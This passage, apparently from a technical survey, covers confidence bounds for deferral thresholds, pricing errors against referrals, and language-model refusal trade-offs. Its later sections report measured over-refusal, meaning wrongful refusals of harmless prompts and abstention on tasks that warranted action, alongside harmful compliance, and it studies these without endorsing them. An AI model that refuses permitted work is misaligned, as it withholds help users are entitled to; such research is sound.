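An operator can do much better by choosing from a list of candidate thresholds. Two papers do this with the Bonferroni correction. *SIFT* (2026), on verifying the written reasoning of language models, calculates an exact binomial bound at level δ/K for each of K candidates. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) makes each of the n calibration scores a candidate and uses level δ/n. Both papers then choose the highest-coverage threshold whose bound is within a limit set in advance. But all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so an operator can also treat them as a confidence band and choose the limit after seeing it.

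The table applies each approach to the same example, with 20% coverage, a measured selective risk of 5% and δ = 0.1.

| Method | Upper bound with 1,000 cases | Upper bound with 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bound, one threshold fixed in advance | 7.6% | 5.7% |
| Exact bounds for 20 thresholds | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| Exact bounds for 1,000 thresholds | 13.3% | 7.1% |
| DKW bands for joint risk and coverage, divided | 30% | 12% |

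The penalty for choosing among 20 thresholds after seeing the results is 2.8 points with 1,000 cases and 0.7 with 10,000. Even with 1,000 thresholds, the penalty is far smaller than that of dividing one band by the other. Dividing the bands is wasteful because it ignores how rare errors are, while the binomial bound uses the number of errors directly. For a system with right-or-wrong answers, a list of 20 well-spaced thresholds with exact bounds is a strong choice and can be computed in a spreadsheet.

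Sesia and Svetnik built a band directly for the ratio. They calculate the event rate among selected patients at each of the 200 thresholds, perturb the data at random 1,000 times, and record how the whole curve moves. Because the band accounts for how closely the rates at neighbouring thresholds move together, it can be much tighter than one that divides δ by 200. It also handles patients whose follow-up ended early, for whom a binomial count isn't available. The band kept the chance of exceeding the 10% limit below δ at every horizon. Like the bootstrap, it relies on large-sample approximations, so they switch to more cautious finite-sample bounds when a threshold selects fewer than 15 patients.

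Losses that aren't simply right or wrong need another approach. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, avoid the division much as Angelopoulos does. They count an accepted case as its loss minus the limit α and a deferred case as 0, then test whether the average is at or below zero. At low coverage most of these values are zero, so their average varies little, and a bound that uses the measured variance can be tighter. If π is the lowest coverage the operator will accept, the margin grows in proportion to 1/√π, compared with 1/π for the cruder bound they compare it with. Lowering π from 20% to 5% therefore doubles the leading part of the margin instead of quadrupling it.

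The certificate covers a selective risk of at most α, coverage of at least π, and usefulness above a reported figure after subtracting a stated penalty for each deferral. All three hold together for whichever setting the operator picks from a grid. On images from COCO, where the loss was the share of pixels labelled wrongly, the method certified settings with 22 points more coverage than a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality. On ADE20K, another image dataset, the Hoeffding bound certified about four points more coverage, because the losses varied more from image to image and there were fewer images.

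The method also needs at least 32·ln(32m/δ)/π calibration cases for m candidate settings and a coverage floor of π. With 20 settings and δ = 0.1, that is about 1,400 cases for a floor of 20% and 28,000 for a floor of 1%. Even ignoring that requirement, its risk test would pass on the example in the table only at limits of about 25% or more. Exact binomial bounds for 20 thresholds pass at 10.4%, so the method is mainly worth considering for partial losses. The operator can choose the setting after seeing the data but must fix α, π and δ beforehand, so the method doesn't help someone who can't yet name a risk limit.

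### Looking again as data arrive

A band's guarantee covers a choice made from one calibration set. But many operators collect labelled cases continuously and recalculate every month, and each recalculation adds a chance of choosing a threshold that looks good by luck.

Foo and Chang (2026), in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, show how quickly the chance of at least one wrong conclusion grows with repeated looks. They study a rule that refers a patient when a model's predicted risk of a rare medical event is above a threshold. Their bands surround each patient's predicted risk rather than an error rate, but the problem of repeated looks is the same. In a simulation, they placed 40 patient profiles exactly at the threshold and counted how often at least one 95% confidence interval wrongly put a profile's risk above or below it.

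| Planned looks at the data | Ordinary 95% intervals | Simultaneous band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 53.9% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 65.1% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 70.6% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 76.2% | 0.4% |

The ordinary intervals fail 18.9% of the time even at a single look, because an error in any of the 40 profiles counts as a failure. The simultaneous band divides the permitted 5% failure rate among all combinations of look and profile. With 20 looks, this makes each interval about twice as wide as an ordinary one, and offsetting the extra width takes roughly four times as many cases. The band fails only 0.4% of the time, so much of the extra width is unnecessary. The division treats the intervals' errors as if they never overlapped, although each look reuses all the earlier data.

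The correction can be smaller for a band on a risk curve, because the DKW inequality already covers all the thresholds and only the looks need correcting. An operator who plans twelve monthly looks can use δ/12 at each. At 1,000 cases, this widens the band for joint risk from 3.4 points to 4.9. The operator has to fix the plan in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover a thirteenth look. An operator who wants to look whenever they like needs a confidence sequence, which is a bound that stays valid over an unlimited number of looks. Foo and Chang don't claim that their method provides one.

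Their application to US birth records also shows that a good overall summary can hide uncertainty about the cases that matter. The data covered 300,000 births, with 1,660 infant deaths within a year, and the referral threshold was a 5% risk. One stopping rule required the model's decisions to be settled for the population as a whole. It was satisfied after 141,345 births, because most infants are clearly at low risk, but 56.8% of the profiles that might need referral were still undecided. A stricter rule that applied only to those profiles was not satisfied even after all 300,000 births, although the model's ability to rank infants by risk had barely changed since the first rule was met. An operator who waits for a risk-coverage curve to look stable can likewise stop collecting data too early if few calibration cases lie near the intended threshold.

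A confidence band doesn't correct for a wrong model either. When Foo and Chang left a curved effect out of their model in a simulation, every run that stopped had certified at least one wrong decision, usually for one profile in 60. Risk-coverage bands avoid this problem because they are computed from actual errors rather than a model of the risk.

### When a band is worth its width

Instead of using a band, one can fix the limit in advance, as Learn then Test requires, or choose a limit on one half of the data and test it on the other. The table shows how low the measured joint risk must be for each method to support a limit of 5%, with 1,000 cases, δ = 0.1 and a system that gets 10% of all cases wrong.

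| Method | Highest measured joint risk that supports a 5% limit |
|---|---|
| Limit and threshold fixed in advance, all 1,000 cases | 4.0% |
| Limit and threshold chosen on 500 cases, tested on the other 500 | 3.6% |
| Bootstrap band | about 3.4% |
| DKW band | 1.6% |

If a law or a contract already sets the limit, fixed-sequence testing usually gives more coverage than a band. In Sesia and Svetnik's cancer simulations, Learn then Test generally selected more patients than the band, but fewer when calibration data were scarce. With few calibration patients, an early threshold can easily fail by chance and end the testing. A band doesn't test thresholds in order, so one noisy point doesn't block the others.

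If nobody can name the limit yet, the operator can either use a band or split the data. Nguyen and colleagues say that neither is better in general. Splitting gives a slightly better bound in the table and is easy to explain to an outsider, but it allows only one attempt. If the chosen limit fails on the second half, or if the staffing budget changes and the operator wants a different threshold, no untouched data is left. Another drawback, which Sarkar and Kuchibhotla point out, is that the benefit seen on the first half won't be exactly the same on new cases. A band lets the operator change the threshold as often as they like, and lets two departments choose different thresholds from the same calibration set.

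For selective risk, the number of accepted cases matters more than the choice of method. At 20% coverage, the short list of exact bounds loses little precision even with 1,000 cases, while the divided DKW bands need far more than 10,000 to be useful. An operator who expects to run at 1% or 2% coverage will struggle with any band and should collect more high-confidence cases first.

A band lets an operator choose any threshold after seeing the curve, but only for one system with one confidence score. An operator who draws the curves of three systems and picks the most attractive needs to use δ/3 for each. With the DKW band and 1,000 cases, that widens the bound on joint risk from 3.4 points to 4.1, which is a small loss compared with unknowingly choosing the system that had the luckiest results.

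## How error costs and the curve's shape set the amount of autonomy

With a confidence band, an operator knows roughly how much risk each point on the curve carries, but still needs a reason to choose one. Chow based the choice on how bad a mistake is compared with a referral. An operator who knows this can work out the best setting from the curve. It makes sense to make the comparison openly, because every risk limit and coverage target already implies one, even if nobody has thought about it.

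### The cost rule

Let C be the cost of an error and D the cost of a deferral. Assume that a right answer from the system costs nothing and, for now, that the person who receives a deferred case always gets it right. If the system has a probability p of being wrong on a case, acting costs pC on average and deferring costs D, so the system should act when p is below D/C. If an error is as bad as 20 deferrals, the system should handle every case on which it is less than 5% likely to be wrong.

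The same rule can be read off the curve. At coverage c, with joint risk J(c), the average cost is

```
cost per case = C · J(c) + D · (1 − c)
```

Raising coverage slightly saves referrals but adds errors at the rate J′(c), the slope of joint risk against coverage. This slope is the error probability of the next case in the confidence ranking. If the confidence score ranks cases well, total cost is lowest where J′(c) = D/C, the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error. The operator therefore keeps accepting cases until the next one's error probability reaches D/C. Selective risk at that point is below D/C because it averages over all the accepted cases, including those with lower error probabilities.

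In the ten-answer example, raising coverage from 30% to 60% is worthwhile if a mistake is less bad than three referrals, and raising it further to 80% is worthwhile only if a mistake is less bad than two.

As an alternative to minimizing the total cost, Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, also proposed minimizing the error rate at a fixed rejection rate. Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, a paper on quantum measurement, point out that deferring everything minimizes the total cost if a deferral costs nothing. They also note that on a yes-or-no question where both mistakes cost the same, a deferral costing at least half as much as an error is never worthwhile, because a random guess does no worse.

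Error costs can also differ by type of mistake, whereas a single limit on the error rate treats all mistakes alike. Suppose that passing an abnormal cervical cell as normal is considered 100 times as bad as a referral, and a false alarm five times as bad. The system may then call a cell normal on its own only if the chance that it is abnormal is below 1%, but it may call a cell abnormal if the chance that it is normal is below 20%.

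### The price inside a limit

Franc and Prusa (2019), in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, proved that setting a price on deferral and setting a risk limit give the same family of optimal rules. Franc and colleagues later extended the proof to coverage targets. All three approaches accept the safest cases first and differ only in how the operator sets the cut-off on error probability. With a price, the cut-off is D/C, the cost of a deferral divided by the cost of an error. With a risk limit λ, it is λ + b, where b is how far the last accepted case can exceed the limit because safer cases offset it. With a coverage target, it is the error probability of the last case needed to reach the target.

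A limit therefore implies that an error costs 1/(λ + b) referrals. Geifman and El-Yaniv's ImageNet results give a rough idea of the implied prices, if the true risk at each setting is taken to equal its limit:

| Change in the risk limit | Share of the newly accepted photographs that are wrong | Cost of an error at which the change breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 4% | 26 referrals |
| 2% to 3% | 8% | 12 referrals |
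| 4% to 5% | 17% | 6 referrals |
| 6% to 7% | 44% | 2.3 referrals |

The seemingly small step from a 6% limit to a 7% limit makes sense only if a mistake is little worse than two referrals. Few people who pick a limit would recognize that as their own opinion.

Training rewards can also implicitly set how bad an error is relative to an abstention. *TIAR* (2026), on teaching language models to abstain, examines a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under that reward, answering is better than abstaining whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, so whoever adopted it has treated an error as twice as bad as an abstention, measured against a right answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this weighting adjustable. For a requested threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15, a wrong one loses 0.85 and an abstention earns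 nothing, so answering is better only when the model is more than 85% likely to be right.

A model may not act on an error penalty stated in its prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave 12 versions of small open models factual questions with a scoring rule in the prompt. An instruction to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which makes an error five times as bad relative to an abstention, changed the rate by less than one point. The models reacted mostly to the wording and barely responded to the threshold, even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was right.

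Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, to the model's rescaled estimate of the probability that its answer was right. Coverage then cannot rise as the threshold rises. But when the rescaling was fitted on one set of questions and used on another, this method scored worse at a 75% threshold than simply telling the model to answer or abstain. The models Moon tested had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon cites earlier work in which four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that always abstains.

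### A flat curve and a steep one

Two invented systems show how much the curve's shape matters. Between 50% and 90% coverage, selective risk rises linearly from 2.0% to 2.2% for System A and from 0.5% to 4.0% for System B. The slope of joint risk gives the error probability of the next case each system would accept. This probability rises from 2.25% at 50% coverage to 2.65% at 90% for A, and from 4.9% to 11.9% for B.

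| Operator's choice | Coverage of A | Coverage of B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk limit of 1.9% | under 50% | 66% |
| Risk limit of 2.3% | at least 90% | 71% |
| An error costs 10 referrals | at least 90% | 79% |
| An error costs 20 referrals | at least 90% | 51% |
| An error costs 40 referrals | 75% | 50% or less |
| An error costs 45 referrals | 50% or less | 50% or less |

Raising the error limit by 0.4 points increases A's coverage from under half of the cases to at least nine in ten, but increases B's by only five points. The choice of limit therefore almost entirely determines how much work people do with A. B's coverage depends mostly on the shape of its curve, so two people whose limits differ by a few tenths of a point will run nearly the same system. Their limits would have to differ by much more, say 1% against 4%, to move B's coverage from 56% to 90%.

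Measurement error also affects the choice of coverage much more for A than for B. With 1,000 accepted calibration cases, the standard error of a 2% risk is about 0.45 points, more than twice the difference between A's risk at 50% and at 90% coverage. An error of that size would move B's coverage by about five points, but it could move A's from 50% to 90%. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 20,000 accepted cases. A's true risk at 90% coverage is within a 2.3% limit, but an exact binomial test with 1,000 accepted cases and δ = 10% would certify that setting only about 11% of the time.

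Setting an error cost doesn't remove this sensitivity. A's best coverage falls from 90% to 50% as the cost of an error rises from 38 to 44 referrals, and hardly anybody could estimate the cost that precisely. But the total cost barely changes over that range. If an error costs 40 referrals, then for every 10,000 cases A costs the equivalent of 9,000 referrals at 50% coverage, 8,875 at 75% and 8,920 at 90%. An operator who looks only at these totals could treat the three settings as equivalent, but going from 50% to 90% saves the staff 4,000 referrals and adds 98 undetected mistakes, which affect the people whose cases they are.

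Applying the same limit to two systems can also mean weighing mistakes inconsistently. At a limit of 2%, A runs at 50% coverage and B at 67%. The next case has an error probability of 2.25% for A and 7.9% for B, so stopping there treats one mistake as equivalent to 44 referrals in A and about 13 in B.

Prices also help an operator choose between systems whose curves cross. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) argue in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* that a Pareto front cannot rank a cheap, error-prone model against an expensive, accurate one, and they propose pricing errors, delays and abstentions in dollars. A and B have the same selective risk at about 68% coverage, and B is safer below that. If an operator can run either system anywhere between 50% and 90% coverage, A is cheaper when an error costs less than about 23 referrals, and B is cheaper when it costs more. A 2.3% limit on selective risk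 would favour A for its higher coverage, even if an error cost 100 referrals. At that price, B at 50% coverage would cost about a third as much in total.

A coverage target, a limit on selective risk and a fixed weight on errors relative to referrals may all give the same operating point today, but they will give different ones when the curve moves. Suppose the operator of B has settled on 67% coverage and the cases then become harder, doubling every error probability. Under a coverage target, B still handles 67% of cases and its selective risk doubles to 4%. Under a 2% limit on selective risk, coverage falls to 56%. If the operator counts one error as equal to 13 referrals, coverage falls to 50% or less. The choice of rule therefore depends partly on whether the operator wants to hold constant the workload, the error rate among accepted cases, or the weight given to errors relative to referrals.

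### Knees, gaps and curves with no acceptable point

A knee is a place where the curve bends sharply. If the next case's error probability jumps from 1% to 10% at 80% coverage, then 80% is the best setting for anyone who thinks an error is between 10 and 100 times as bad as a referral. People who disagree about how bad errors are can therefore still agree on the setting. Zellinger and Thomson recommend calculating the best option over a range of error prices because the same option is often best across a wide range.

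Some curves have gaps, which are ranges of coverage that the operator can't reach or should never choose. Gemini-3.1-Pro had such gaps in the clinical audits because it reported few distinct confidence values. Changing the limit then has no effect until the next threshold qualifies, when coverage jumps.

Poor ranking produces a subtler gap. Suppose a system has three settings:

| Coverage | Selective risk | Joint risk |
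|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0% | 0.40% |
| 70% | 3.0% | 2.10% |
| 90% | 3.2% | 2.88% |

All three settings are on the Pareto front, and a 3.1% limit on selective risk picks the one with 70% coverage, but no error cost makes that setting the least costly. If an error costs less than about 20 referrals, 90% coverage has the lowest total cost, and if it costs more, 40% does. This happens because the score ranks some riskier cases ahead of safer ones: the system is wrong on 5.7% of the cases between 40% and 70% coverage, but on only 3.9% of those between 70% and 90%. Randomly mixing the 40% and 90% settings also gives 70% coverage, with a lower joint risk of 1.89%. The equivalence that Franc and colleagues proved doesn't hold here because it assumes that the system accepts the safest cases first.

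Some risk-coverage curves have no acceptable operating point. If even the most confident answers are wrong 2% of the time, no threshold meets a 1% error limit, and an operator who considers an error as bad as 100 referrals should defer every case. The limit and the cost rule can disagree when referrals are costly, because the cost rule always recommends a setting, even if the limit rules out all of them. If a referral is 60% as bad as an error, the cost rule has the system act on cases with up to a 60% chance of error. A clinic with too few doctors might accept that, but a regulator probably wouldn't, which is a good reason to combine the cost rule with a limit.

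### What moves the curve

Everything so far takes the curve as given, but an operator who dislikes all its points may be able to get a better one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a system is from perfect ordering, in which it accepts all its right answers before any wrong one. For a system with accuracy a, the perfectly ordered curve is

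```
selective risk = 0            for coverage up to a
selective risk = 1 − a/c      for coverage c above a
```

The gap to perfect ordering is the real selective risk minus the risk under that ordering. For the ten answers, the gap at 60% coverage is 16.7 percentage points, because the risk under perfect ordering is zero there. At 80% coverage the gap is zero, because both orderings withhold two wrong answers and so have a risk of 25%. The average gap over all coverages is the excess AURC, which Geifman and colleagues introduced.

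Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five causes:

- irreducible noise, where the input doesn't determine the right answer
- a model too simple for the task
- a confidence score that ranks the answers badly
- too few test cases
- imperfect training, or new cases that differ from the old ones

The paper presents these as terms that add up to an upper bound on the gap, but the bound can fail as printed. Suppose the correct answer is a coin flip in half the cases. A classifier that always answers "yes" is wrong on all the other cases, and its score ranks those cases first. At 25% coverage the gap is 100 points, but the terms for noise, model and ranking add up to only 50. The list is still useful for diagnosis, and the paper's experiments support it without relying on the bound.

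Those experiments used an artificial task and standard image sets. More powerful networks came closer to perfect ordering, and the curves were worse for the photographs on which human labellers disagreed most. The curves moved further from perfect ordering on artificially corrupted images and on cancer slides from a different hospital system.

Rabanser and Papernot also compared ways of improving the confidence score. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number, greatly improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most because it changes the order of the answers, and a rescaling that preserves that order can't move the curve.

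Such a rescaling still matters to an operator who weighs deferrals against errors, because the rule compares the probability of error with D/C. An overconfident system that ranks its answers correctly has a good curve but will answer too often. The probability only has to be accurate enough to show whether it is above or below D/C. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that when a deferral is 0.2 times as bad as an error, it is enough to know that an answer is more than 80% likely to be right. It makes no difference whether the figure is 88% or 96%.

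This helps to explain A's flat curve. Either A's score doesn't separate its mistakes from its correct answers, or the mistakes are unpredictable. In the first case, an ensemble or a separately trained error detector may steepen the curve. In the second, a better score won't help. If experts disagree about one scan in 50 and nothing in the image shows which one, every threshold leaves a risk of about 2%, and only better labels or additional tests would reduce it. The operator can train a second model to predict the first one's errors. If it does better than the existing score, the ranking can be improved, but if it doesn't, the mistakes may still be predictable.

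### Harms that resist a price

Franc and Prusa mention medical diagnosis as a field where the cost of a deferral is hard to define, and the cost of an error is harder still. Zellinger and Thomson try to calculate it for a diagnosis in four steps. A malpractice suit costs about $500,000, and two thirds of suits involve a real medical error. A doctor faces about one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, and they assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. That makes 1,000 errors for every two thirds of a justified suit, or $333 per error. (They introduce the estimate as "about $1,000".)

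The result depends heavily on guesses. If a doctor's review costs $30, an error price of $333 puts B at 74% coverage, and a price of $1,000 puts it at 50% or less. A more serious problem is that the calculation measures only what an error costs the organization that runs the system, so it leaves out injured patients who never sue. If one diagnosis in 20 were wrong, the price would fall to $67, because each error would be less likely to lead to a suit. A hospital that made more mistakes would then conclude that each one mattered less.

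Some people object to putting a price on errors at all, because no sum makes a hospital indifferent to a preventable death, and a patient may reasonably want a promise that doesn't change with the cost of staff. The usual reply is that setting a limit instead still implies a price, as the ImageNet limits showed. That is true, but it doesn't prove that anyone would endorse the implied price after considering it. A hospital that promised a 2% limit as a duty to patients can consistently keep it when referrals become more expensive.

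Much of the difficulty in weighing errors comes from expressing them in dollars. A radiologist who can't put a dollar value on a missed tumour may still be able to say how many extra scans she would read to prevent one. If she says 50, the system should handle only scans with an error probability below 2%. If her hospital has set a limit that implies 13, she and the hospital can debate that specific difference. An operator can also set a limit on the gravest harms and assign costs to the rest, the same division Pareto Testing makes between controlled risks and free objectives.

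The cost rule works best for mistakes that are common, separate and repairable. It treats 100 errors as 100 times as bad as one, which is wrong if the hundredth causes the screening programme to be shut down. For very rare harms, it requires a probability that nobody can measure. If a harm is as bad as 100,000 referrals, the system should act only when the chance of causing it is below 0.001%. Even if the calibration set contained no such harm, certifying that the average risk is that low at δ = 10% would take about 230,000 accepted cases.

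## Safety and usefulness in language models

Deferral sends a case to someone who will deal with it, but a language model's refusal usually leaves the user with nothing. For language models, usefulness therefore replaces coverage, and it falls with each wrongful refusal of a harmless request. Harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model answers with unsafe content, replaces risk. The wrongful refusal rate is calculated over harmless requests and harmful compliance over harmful ones, and a model can do badly on both.

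*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both rates for 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts. Two of the models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, also served as graders and sorted each of the roughly 7.1 million replies into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) used a finer scale. Its grader, also a language model, first decided whether a reply broke the content policy, then scored the safe replies for helpfulness from 1 (a bare refusal) to 4 (a full answer). The average helpfulness score has the same weakness as selective risk, because it covers only safe replies and so describes a different group of replies for each model.

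For agents, usefulness is the share of tasks completed, and the unsafe outcome is an unjustified action. *AgentAbstain* (2026) mixes tasks an agent should carry out with tasks it should decline, and counts mistakes on both.

### What the test set and the grader contribute

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. If half of the test requests are harmful, 95% of its refusals are justified, but that share falls to 15% if only 1% of requests are harmful. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) scores refusals by F1, which combines the share of refusals that are justified with the share of harmful requests refused. Its test set has 500 harmless queries and a standard collection of harmful ones, and more harmless queries would have lowered every model's score. The mix also affects the best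 operating point, because a suspiciously worded request is less likely to come from someone with bad intentions when harmful requests are rarer.

Reporting separate rates for harmful and harmless requests should avoid this problem. Al Hasan and Biswas report such rates on XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, but they seem to have divided by all 450, since their rates match whole numbers of prompts out of that total. If so, Llama-3-8B wrongly refused 7.6% of the safe prompts, not 4.2%, and DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 28% of the unsafe ones, not 12.4%.

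The choice of prompts matters even more. BOLD contains neutral text openings from Wikipedia, OR-Bench contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and ToxiGen is built around hate speech. OR-Bench and ToxiGen also include harmful prompts.

| Model | Wrongful refusals, BOLD | Wrongful refusals, OR-Bench | Wrongful refusals, ToxiGen | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench | Harmful compliance, ToxiGen |
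|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.8% | 11.1% | 17.1% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 29.7% | 0.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.03% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Airavata-7B | 0.6% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 11.7% | 4.2% |

On OR-Bench, DeepSeek's model looks dangerous and Llama looks safe. On ToxiGen, both produce almost no harmful content, and only Llama's refusals are notable.

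Graders add their own errors. The two in this audit agreed closely on which models refuse too much (a correlation of 0.990) but poorly on which models comply with harmful requests (0.356). One put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance on ToxiGen at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. With harm this rare, the grader's false alarms can swamp the signal. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, a model that produces harmful content 0.1% of the time will appear to do so about 1.1% of the time. (The authors' human check doesn't settle which grader is better. It reports that a person agreed with one grader in 47 of 50 disputed cases and with the other in 41, which is impossible if the graders gave different labels in each.)

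### Conformal Arbitrage

An operator with two models can combine them to get a range of trade-offs between the two. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) pairs a "Primary" model, chosen for being useful or cheap, with a "Guardian", which is either a person or a more cautious or accurate model. The method assumes that each question has a fixed list of possible answers.

1. The Primary gives every possible answer a score.
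2. The system keeps the top answer and any others within a distance λ of its score.
3. If only one answer is left, the system uses it. Otherwise the Guardian picks one from those that remain.

With λ = 0.1 and scores of 0.50, 0.45, 0.03 and 0.02, the first two answers go to the Guardian. With scores of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the Primary acts alone. With a larger λ, the Guardian handles more answers.

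To set λ, the operator runs both models on a set of calibration questions. The loss on each question is the Guardian's score for its highest-scoring answer minus its score for the best answer still on the list. This loss is zero if the highest-scoring answer is on the list, and it can't rise as λ grows, because raising λ never removes answers from the list. The operator then uses conformal risk control to pick the smallest λ that keeps the average loss on new questions within a limit α. The Guardian's scores define the loss, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those scores are.

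Overman and Bayati first tested a trade-off between cost and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 684 multiple-choice questions built around common misconceptions. GPT-4.1 nano was the Primary and GPT-4.1 the Guardian. They calibrated on 400 questions, tested on the other 284, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. They compared the results with those of a router that picked a model at random, with the odds set so that the average cost was the same.

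| Policy | Accuracy | Random routing at the same cost | Cost per 1,000 questions | Questions sent to the Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 55.9% | – | $0.03 | 0% |
| Quota of 25% | 62.1% | 63.2% | $0.19 | 28% |
| Quota of 20% | 67.2% | 65.3% | $0.23 | 34% |
| Quota of 10% | 76.6% | 73.5% | $0.41 | 62% |
| Quota of 5% | 80.6% | 79.0% | $0.52 | 79% |
| Guardian alone | 83.3% | – | $0.62 | 100% |

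The gain over random routing is at most about three points, and at the loosest quota random routing wins. A small model's stated confidence is a weak guide to when it needs help. The shortened list also hurts, because the Primary sometimes removes the right answer before the Guardian sees it. When Overman and Bayati let the Guardian choose from all four answers, the gain rose to about five points at the looser quotas, for slightly more money. With the stronger GPT-4.1 mini as the Primary, a 2.5% quota matched the Guardian's accuracy at 61% of its cost. (The paper's text gives 40%, which is roughly the saving.)

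The second experiment, which is closer to safety, used 3,552 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the data set from the MultiRisk experiments. Each prompt had two replies, one that annotators had marked as more helpful and one they had marked as safer. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness and was told to ignore safety. The Guardian was a rule that always picked the reply with the lower severity label. Usefulness was the share of prompts on which the system chose the more helpful reply, and harm was the average excess severity of its choice, on a scale up to 3.

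GPT-4.1 alone scored 51.9% on usefulness with an excess severity of 0.68, and the Guardian alone scored 15.6% with an excess severity of 0. At a quota of 0.3, the combination of the two scored 32.5% with an excess severity of 0.245, while random routing scored 28.8% at the same severity. The combination scored higher than random routing at all six quotas, by one to four percentage points.

Both ends of this front are weak. Choosing between two replies at random would match the annotators 50% of the time, so GPT-4.1 hardly agreed with them about helpfulness. The researchers kept only pairs in which the more helpful reply was not the safer one, so a perfect safety rule should have scored 0%, not 15.6%. The annotators' choice of the safer reply therefore contradicts the severity labels in about one pair in six. The Guardian also used those labels directly, which no deployed model can do. The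 experiment shows that a threshold can do better than chance at combining two policies, but it provides little evidence about free-text replies, for which Overman and Bayati note that the method would need a different loss.

### Moving along a front and shifting it

A model that starts refusing more harmful requests may have become better at recognizing them, or it may just refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F the share of harmless ones, and z the function that turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve:

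```
discriminability  d′ = z(H) − z(F)
criterion         c  = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]
```

A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2.56. If a new setting raises those rates to 97% and 25%, d′ stays at 2.56 and the model has moved along its front. If the model instead refuses 97% of harmful requests and still only 10% of harmless ones, d′ rises to 3.16 and the front has shifted.

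Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this test to system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. They ran 13 models on the same requests under eight kinds of prompt, each at three levels of detail. Prompts that told the model to refuse lowered the criterion in all 13 models compared with prompts that told it to answer, from 0.55 to 0.30 on average. At a d′ of 2.4, about the average, this raises refusals from 74% to 82% of harmful requests and from 4.0% to 6.7% of harmless ones. More detailed prompts also increased refusals, but the average d′ barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). d′ differed far more between models than between prompts. The evidence is good for the ten open-weight models, which were tested on 850 requests each, but thin for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro,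 which were tested on 28 to 30.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a similar split when models decide whether to act. Activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activations, raised the rate at which a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model called a tool from 37% to 55%, while its accuracy fell by three points. Across the models they tested, steering changed the readiness to act but did not significantly change the ability to tell when action was warranted. Training on correct answers improved that ability and also changed the readiness to act.

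New model generations can do either. *AgentAbstain* reports d′ and c for successive models, and the rates below follow from those figures.

| Model | Abstains when it should | Abstains when it should act | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older DeepSeek model | 56% | 13% | 1.27 |
| Newer DeepSeek model | 46% | 8% | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 21% | 1.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 9% | 1.78 |

DeepSeek's newer model differs from its predecessor mostly in acting more often. GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-5.4 at telling when to act from when to abstain, but it also abstains less often when it should, so an operator who cares only about unwarranted acts would find it worse. Because it discriminates better, GPT-5.5 can beat GPT-5.4 at both acting and abstaining correctly at some other setting, if the operator can reach that setting.

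If each model is measured at only one point, a shift in the trade-off curve is proven only when the new model is better on both safety and usefulness. Otherwise, proving a shift requires testing each model at several settings on the same requests, or comparing d′, which assumes that the evidence for harm is normally distributed with the same spread for harmful and harmless requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth also count a safe partial answer to a harmful request as a failure to refuse, so their d′ can underrate models trained to give such answers.

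### Safe partial answers

Refusal training rewards a model for choosing correctly between complying and refusing. Yuan and colleagues instead trained a model with safe-completion, in which the reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe reply gets no reward however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it doesn't help. The model does best by helping as much as the policy allows or by suggesting a safe alternative.

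To isolate the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of one model that differed only in safety training. It also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5, which had the new safety training. Three to five people judged each pair of replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
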